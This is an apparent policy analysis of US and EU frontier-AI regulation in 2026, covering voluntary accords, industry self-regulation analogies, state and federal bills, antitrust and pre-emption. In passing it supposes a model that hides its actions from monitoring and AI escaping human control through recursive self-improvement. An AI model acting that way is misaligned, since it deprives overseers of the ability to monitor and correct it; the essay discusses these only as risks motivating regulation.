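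Nobody had the authority to decide whether Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro breached the Seoul commitments. Google made the model publicly available in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing the company of violating the commitments. Google maintained that it was keeping its promises and had called the first version experimental.

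The promise to stop has the same gap. Since Seoul, OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened their own rules on holding back, but no authority was responsible for deciding whether this broke their commitments.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

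- Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- A separate internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

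This structure is sensible and improves on the 2023 commitments. It covers training as well as release, which matters after the Hugging Face attack, and it makes a particular group of directors responsible for acting. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to that company's board. The companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, and no public body enforces it.

The clearest step by a signatory since then is Anthropic's agreement with METR. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced the agreement, but Amodei had already promised embedded evaluators before signing the accord, so the company would probably have done this anyway. The test of OpenAI's monitoring system, which METR published on 22 October, covered one control for three weeks, which is useful but much less than a standing external audit of every control. The companies also agreed to meet regularly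 to develop common standards. Ten weeks is too short to call the accord a failure, but there is little public evidence that it has changed what any signatory does.

People close to the accord disagree about what should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves room for later laws, so a safety organisation could use it as a first draft of one. Amodei has since proposed including embedded evaluators and audits in a federal statute. Opponents of regulation could also use the accord as evidence that no statute is necessary.

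The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which companies discussed at the White House in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the rules were confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by ARI, a US advocacy group, asked Trump to release them. Researchers could score the 2023 commitments because they were public, but outsiders can't do the same for a secret framework.

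### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. More polluting companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the association did not require outside inspections or punish members that ignored the codes. King and Lenox concluded that companies could join for the good reputation without following the codes.

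Later research partly supports a more favourable view. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar plants owned by non-members. But in a companion study, they found that the programme reduced industrial accidents. A likely reason is that an accident harms the company's own plant and workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, we should expect AI companies to keep promises about outages and stolen weights more reliably than promises about catastrophes, where most of the victims would be outsiders.

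The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, inspect and grade every nuclear plant roughly every two years. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO presented the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

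Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, and the United States has had no comparable accident since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after 1979, so the improvement is not all due to INPO. The industry is still the strongest example of self-regulation in a dangerous technology, and it differs fairly clearly from Responsible Care.

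| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Nobody from outside | Expert teams from one institute | An evaluator that each company chooses |
| Who sees the results? | Mainly the company itself | Rival executives, insurers and the NRC | The company's board |
| What does failure cost? | Very little | Higher premiums, shame among peers and possible closure by the NRC | Possible bad publicity |
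| Do members compete? | Yes | Very little, since most were regional monopolies | Intensely |
| Does one member's accident hurt the rest? | Somewhat | Severely | Unclear |

The last two rows are the least favourable to AI. Nuclear utilities could share safety methods without losing customers to one another, and they all knew that another meltdown might close the whole industry. AI companies compete for the same customers, and some OpenAI users threatened to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI only delayed a model. A catastrophe might lead governments to restrict every developer, but a smaller accident at one company could easily help its rivals.

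Even INPO's criticism had little effect at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the management privately for years. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the utility's board that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives soon left.

Safety organisations could help create some of INPO's advantages before any law passes. They could develop a common inspection method, so that companies' results are comparable, and persuade insurers or large customers to ask for it. But a frontier developer can choose an easier evaluator or do without one, whereas a nuclear utility that wanted to avoid INPO still had to satisfy the NRC.

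## What a domestic law would have to require

A law could stop developers from choosing an easy evaluator or none at all. It could also reduce the disadvantage careful developers face when they spend time and money on precautions that a careless rival skips. Requiring developers to pass a test makes the careless rival spend that time and money too, while requiring them to publish information only shows outsiders who is being careful.

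### Frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

The mildest option is to require developers to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it, so a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. But each company still decides what its framework contains, so a developer with strict rules takes a bigger legal risk than a rival with vague ones. This could slightly increase the competitive disadvantage of having strict rules.

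A company that writes its own safety rules has an advantage in arguments about what they mean, as an early dispute under SB 53 shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model so capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A law can reduce the company's advantage by letting a regulator set minimum contents for every framework.

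Incident reporting is slightly stronger, because companies have to report events they would rather keep quiet. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to warn the authorities if people are in imminent danger. Reports can help rivals avoid the same mistake, but they don't make anyone slow down.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face probably didn't qualify on that ground. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would drop this condition, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

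Whistleblower protection makes both duties harder to evade, since a company that hides an incident risks being reported by its own staff. It doesn't change what the company may build or release. Anthropic and OpenAI both want these protections to apply across the industry.

These three instruments make up most of American state law on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act goes further.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
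|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10^25 |
| Which developers? | Most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million | Any that put such a model on the EU market |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect weights |
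| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Illinois passed a third state law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency legislation and says Anthropic helped pass all three.

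The EU's duties reduce the competitive penalty somewhat, because every developer selling in Europe has to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever its own framework says. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it probably wouldn't cover a prototype that a developer doesn't plan to release, like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack.

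Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. SB 53 has applied for 11 months, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models for four months, and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet.

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and the EU's equals 11 days. Neither fine is likely to deter a company that expects to win the whole market by skipping a precaution, as in the race models of Han and colleagues.

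### Audits and liability

Mandatory audits prevent a developer from opting out and make its rivals pay for audits too. How much they reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful depends on what the auditor checks. A company with a weak safety framework will pass if the auditor only checks whether it followed that framework. An auditor who assesses the danger itself can make the company do more to reduce it.

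The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they had complied with their frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

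The bill's standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor standard for a private assessor to apply, because a model's high profits could justify a great deal of danger to people who may get few of the benefits. The developer would also pick its own IVO, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random is better on this point.

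Liability makes a careless developer pay for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough.

If skipping a precaution adds a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, a company that could pay the full amount faces an expected cost of $100 million and should be willing to spend almost that much on the precaution. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion faces an expected cost of only $20 million. The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the share of the harm that the company would pay for. A victim also has to prove what the company did wrong, which may take years and depend on records that only the company has.

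Liability is still useful because it doesn't require a regulator to predict what will go wrong. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making AI developers easier to sue (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Campaigners should check whether bills on other subjects also weaken liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants any federal law to specify that compliance creates no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability.

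### Approval before release

An approval law forbids developers to release a model until an authority or a licensed assessor has approved it. Careless rivals then have to take the precautions too, so the law can remove most of the competitive disadvantage that careful developers face within the country.

A power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer may release its model unless the Secretary of Commerce orders otherwise. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, after which the Secretary needs a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer challenges an order, the Secretary has to justify it. Under an approval law, the developer has to wait if nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. This difference matters a great deal because current tests are unreliable.

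The following example compares a reporting law with an approval law. A careful developer finishes a model and discovers that it sometimes hides its actions from monitoring, a defect that takes ten weeks to fix. In two weeks a rival will finish an equally good model with the same defect, and the rival won't fix it unless forced to. Under the approval law, the evaluator takes four weeks to review a model. A developer whose model fails has to fix it and then wait for another four-week review.

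| Law and outcome | Careful developer releases | Rival releases | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law, careful developer fixes the defect | Week 10 | Week 2 | Rival, by 8 weeks |
| Reporting law, careful developer doesn't fix it | Week 0 | Week 2 | Careful developer, by 2 weeks |
| Approval law, evaluator catches the rival's defect | Week 14 | Week 20 | Careful developer, by 6 weeks |
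| Approval law, evaluator misses the rival's defect | Week 14 | Week 6 | Rival, by 8 weeks |

Under the reporting law, the careful developer goes from two weeks ahead to eight weeks behind by fixing the defect. The public might learn about the rival's defect from its published report, but only if the rival looked for it. Under the approval law, the careful developer ends up ahead if the evaluator is competent, because the rival loses time on a failed review.

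The careful developer could also gamble by submitting its model without fixing the defect. It saves ten weeks if the evaluator misses the defect and loses four weeks if the evaluator catches it. Fixing the defect first is faster on average only if the evaluator catches more than 10 out of 14 such defects, or about 71%. A law could lower that threshold by making developers wait longer after a failed review.

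An approval law with a bad evaluator may therefore be little better than a reporting law. It also delays the careful developer by four weeks, and a foreign rival that doesn't sell in the country can ignore it.

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, for testing before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI's capacity limits how effective the requirement can be. Even with the power to block releases, CAISI would stop only 45% of defects if it finished half its reviews on time and caught 90% of the defects in those models.

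A law that requires approval only before release also lets a developer spend months using an unapproved model for its own research, which is when AI speeds up the development of more AI.

### Limits on the pace of development

The strongest legal measure limits how fast developers may improve their models. If it binds every serious rival, a careful developer can spend time on safety without falling behind. It also addresses a danger that approving models individually can miss. Even if each model passes its tests, models may improve faster than people can learn to control them.

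Amodei's version is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build future ones. This is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). If AI escapes human control after six generations, as in Häggström's example, the legal waiting period would delay the escape by at most 12 to 18 months, compared with 84 days under Anthropic's rule. That would give safety researchers roughly the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

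The delay would be shorter in practice because researchers can keep working during the wait and still use the previous model, which may be nearly as good. The rule is also easy to break in secret. An outsider can see when a company releases a model but not which model wrote last week's training code, so only someone with access to the company's internal systems could enforce the wait. This is probably why Amodei combines the speed limit with embedded evaluators.

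A government could instead cap the growth of capabilities or of inputs such as computing power. Computing power is easier to measure than capabilities, but a fixed cap on it slows progress less than it seems to. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with constant computing power still has the equivalent of six times as much after a year.

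No US state or federal law yet limits the pace of AI development. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### The federal bills

Three federal proposals were open in early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

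| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | Yes, if the model is unacceptably dangerous |
| Are there binding federal safety standards? | No | Approval is required | Yes, and models must meet them |
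| Can the government limit the pace? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it override stronger state laws? | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities or development inputs grow, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

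The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate. If that continues, those 18 months will bring as much progress as three years used to.

Legislators could bring some duties into force early. A legal duty to let auditors in could start much sooner than a full set of technical standards, because companies that have signed the White House accord have already promised external audits. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

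All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place, a big change from July. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Its official summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In exchange, it would have imposed much larger penalties than California's, up to $1 million per violation per day and up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order.

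Safety organisations had asked for more. In a September letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), a coalition including Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports said any federal law should, at a minimum, have the government set safety standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further. Only the SAFE AI Act draft clearly meets all three requirements. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first.

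### What the companies propose

Amodei's plan in September 2026 had three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. In November Amodei turned the domestic part into five principles for legislation:

- Developers should have to assess the risks of their models.
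- Outsiders should test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators should have employee-like access inside each company.
- A speed limit should prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Governments should be able to pace the frontier of AI as a whole.

These principles cover most of the scale, and Amodei wants existing liability to remain alongside them. He had already proposed in June that the government be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. That power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, a reasonable worry when any official can block one company's product and approve its rival's.

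In October, Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. The November principles, which came about six weeks later, would require considerably more. A safety organisation that works with Anthropic should ask whether the company will support bill text that contains them.

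The other developers agree on less than their public statements suggest. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (July 2026) found that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and one body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

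*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) later compared the companies' policy papers in more detail. OpenAI wants to make CAISI the government's main testing body, but its current agenda doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. In 2023 OpenAI went further and openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It now thinks every state law should require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, as a step towards a national standard.

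Google proposes a new body that industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to this body that it had met the requirements. Established audit firms would check companies every year, at first mainly to see whether they had followed their own procedures. This would make the plan closer to SB 53 than to an approval law.

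Microsoft's main plan dates from 2023 and is stronger in form than Google's. Under it, a new regulator would license powerful models before deployment, as well as the data centres that train them, and developers would give notice of large training runs. That would remove much of the competitive penalty and might let the government act before a dangerous model exists. But Microsoft wrote the plan before the events that made regulation likely, so it's weaker evidence of what the company would support now.

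Meta, by contrast, rejects review before release. It would rather share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training, and warns that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. This access would help officials spot dangers early but wouldn't let them do anything about them.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to slow down together by signing a contract instead of going through the legislature. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. A court might treat an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models the same way. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can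 go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Safety isn't a reliable defence for restricting competition. In 1978 a professional association that had banned engineers from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

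There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American car manufacturers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to solve the pollution problem, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI developers could similarly use an agreement to limit competition on safety while claiming to promote safety.

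Competition law still allows a developer to slow down by itself, and companies to lobby jointly for a law that would slow all of them. They can usually publish safety research and develop common tests, since courts weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition. A conditional pause is legally riskier. If one chief executive publicly promises to stop when a named competitor does, the authorities might treat the promise as an invitation to collude.

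An antitrust exemption would let developers discuss and sign an agreement about pace without this risk. Congress has created similar protection before. The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they stay within the agreement's terms. An exemption for AI could also require officials to attend the meetings, publish the agreement and set an expiry date. It should cover training and the use of AI in research, but not prices, wages or customers.

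However, an exemption doesn't require any developer to sign an agreement, and one that refuses can overtake those that sign. Labs could also use the exemption to collude for profit. In Gan's model, the pace that maximises the labs' joint profits is also much safer than racing, so regulators could find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

A law that limits everyone's pace avoids most of these problems. Companies that obey a government limit aren't conspiring, and those that don't want to cooperate have to obey it too. An exemption is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while a legislature is still deciding. Even with an American exemption, developers that operate in Europe would still have to comply with European competition law.

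### Objections to binding rules

Critics say that AI changes too quickly for legislation. Amodei gave this as a reason for supporting only transparency laws until 2026. Nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to go further. A statute could still specify technical details that soon become obsolete. Legislators can reduce this risk by writing the goal into the statute and letting an agency update the tests, as the SAFE AI Act draft would, though a hostile or captured agency could also weaken the tests.

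Legal thresholds are already out of date. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer. The company could probably have released some of the world's most capable models without triggering the duties that apply to each new frontier model.

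A lower compute threshold helps only for a while. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need fewer than 10^25, the EU's threshold, in about 15 months. The July FRONTIER Act made this problem worse by letting officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. A better rule would cover any company that spends at least a set amount on AI development and any model that reaches a set level of capability. EU law already does part of this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

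A shortage of skilled regulators is harder to fix. The people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them, and the example above shows how much depends on a competent evaluator. But the number of people needed is fairly small. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks. If five developers each released four major models a year, assessing them all this thoroughly would take about 12 full-time staff. A serious regulator would want many more, but even 120 would be a small agency. The Institute for Security and Technology also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private market of assessors.

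Small firms worry about costs that large ones can easily afford, but most current proposals exempt them. In the July FRONTIER Act, the framework and annual audit applied only to developers that had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO requirement started at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would still have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, but these duties are modest for any company that can afford such a training run.

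The exemption leaves a gap, because a small company could copy a large one's methods and build a dangerous model cheaply. Approval laws also create a harder problem for companies that release open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. A regulator might reasonably demand more evidence before such a release, which would favour the large companies that sell access to closed models. Safety organisations that support approval should expect this complaint from people with no interest in protecting the largest developers.

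## How campaigns for binding law succeed and fail

American laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure, but some began as much stronger bills. Campaigners have to get a bill through a legislature, persuade a governor or president to sign it, and then defend it against people who want to replace it, and someone can demand a concession at every stage. California's record is the most instructive because the same senator tried twice to pass a frontier AI law.

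### California's first attempt

California was a sensible place to start. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and no developer would want to stop selling to a state of nearly 40 million people. The legislature sits for most of the year and has a large Democratic majority. But the governor can veto bills, and legislators haven't overridden a veto in more than 40 years, so a campaign has to win over the governor as well as a majority of legislators.

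Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its three sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have to guard against disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

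The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before most of the bill's opponents had organised. Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator then lobbied against it. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt academic and open-source work. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

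The unusual mix of supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, SAG-AFTRA, and more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers. The employees' letter is an example of how insiders can help a campaign for binding rules, since legislators had reason to listen to people asking for limits on their own employers.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company wanted the state to punish developers after a disaster instead of policing their precautions, and it opposed creating a new regulator. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He replaced the proposed regulator with a small board, removed perjury charges for false safety statements, and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing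 it. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

Wiener therefore made large concessions in return for one company's lukewarm approval. He may have needed them to get the bill through the Assembly, which passed it by about three to one. But a campaign should ask what it will get for each concession, and preferably get a written answer.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting.

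### What survived in SB 53

Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group of experts on how to regulate frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluation. In July Wiener rebuilt a narrower bill, SB 53, around these recommendations. It would then be awkward for Newsom to call the basic idea unworkable, because his own experts had proposed it.

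Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards. Wiener gave up a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 as the legislature passed it | SB 53 |
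|---|---|---|
| Can a developer release a dangerous model? | Not if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
| Must it be able to shut the model down? | Yes | No |
| Are there outside audits? | Every year from 2026 | No |
| How soon must it report an incident? | 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
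| Are whistleblowers protected? | Yes | Yes, but fewer of them |

For a model with $100 million of training compute, the maximum first penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain why he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models and ignores how people use them. More likely, he signed it because it required much less of the companies and had his experts' approval. Legislators should take a governor's objections seriously, but meeting the published ones may not be enough to get a bill signed.

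The second campaign also showed that small groups need money for lawyers. While Encode was working on SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed its communications about the bill as part of the company's legal fight with Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode denied that he was funding it and considered the subpoena intimidation.

### New York's bill after it passed

In New York, most of the bargaining happened after the vote. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if the legislature promises to amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's law. The deal she signed in December removed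 the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and got a new office within the state's financial regulator.

In both states, the legislature voted by a large margin to forbid dangerous releases, but the governor kept the prohibition from becoming law. A campaign that directs nearly all its effort at legislators may therefore be lobbying the wrong people.

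### Whether to ask for too much first

SB 1047 did not become law, but SB 53 might not exist without it. Suppose a strong bill has a 15% chance of becoming law and a weak one has a 60% chance. If the campaign gets only one attempt, the strong bill is the better choice only if it would reduce risk more than four times as much as the weak one.

Now suppose that the campaign can return with the weak bill a year after the strong one fails, and that the weak bill then has a 50% chance of passing. If the strong law is worth S and the weak law W, starting with the strong bill has an expected value of 0.15S + 0.85 × 0.5W. This is more than the 0.6W expected from starting with the weak bill whenever S is more than about 1.2 times W. These numbers are invented, and the comparison ignores any harm from a year's delay and assumes that nobody could strengthen the weak law later. But the chance of a second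 attempt matters a lot, and the campaign loses it if Congress stops states from legislating in the meantime.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. By November Republicans were trying to revive the idea (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress didn't pass that version either.

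The administration then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps it took. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that existing federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws, such as Colorado's.

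Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has argued at each step that the president and the commission have no power to do this. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can pressure a state into weakening one. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices, which EPIC said removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado was also under pressure from businesses, which had complained about the law from the start. Campaigners should plan for the years after a law passes, when they will need lawyers and friendly legislators as much as before.

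Congress also returned to the subject in 2026. The first draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, was narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would not block state laws on protecting minors, on people who use or deploy AI, or on states' own purchases.

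The "narrow" pre-emption clause barred states from regulating transparency, audits and incident reporting, which were almost everything that California and New York had managed to pass laws on for frontier AI. Such a clause could therefore set back a safety organisation's work more than a broad one with exceptions for catastrophic risk.

Trahan's revised bill of November 2026 would set a federal floor instead, overriding only weaker state laws. This is much better for safety groups, but someone has to decide which law is stricter. That's easy if one law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and the other gives them 15 days, but much harder if a state requires an annual audit by any competent firm and Congress requires a less frequent one by a licensed assessor. A good bill would specify who decides and keep the state law in force until they do.

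The other two federal bills open in December don't override stronger state laws either, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. State legislators are partly responsible for this shift, because if California and New York had passed nothing, nobody would have had to bargain over their laws.

### How Congress failed to act in September 2026

The summer's incidents gave campaigners their best, though brief, opportunity so far in Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By the next day, they disagreed about how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge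 in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the negotiators' draft, which would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models, but would also pre-empt state laws. Twenty safety organisations and allies replied on 16 September with their joint letter to Senate leaders, which opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Bores signed as an individual.

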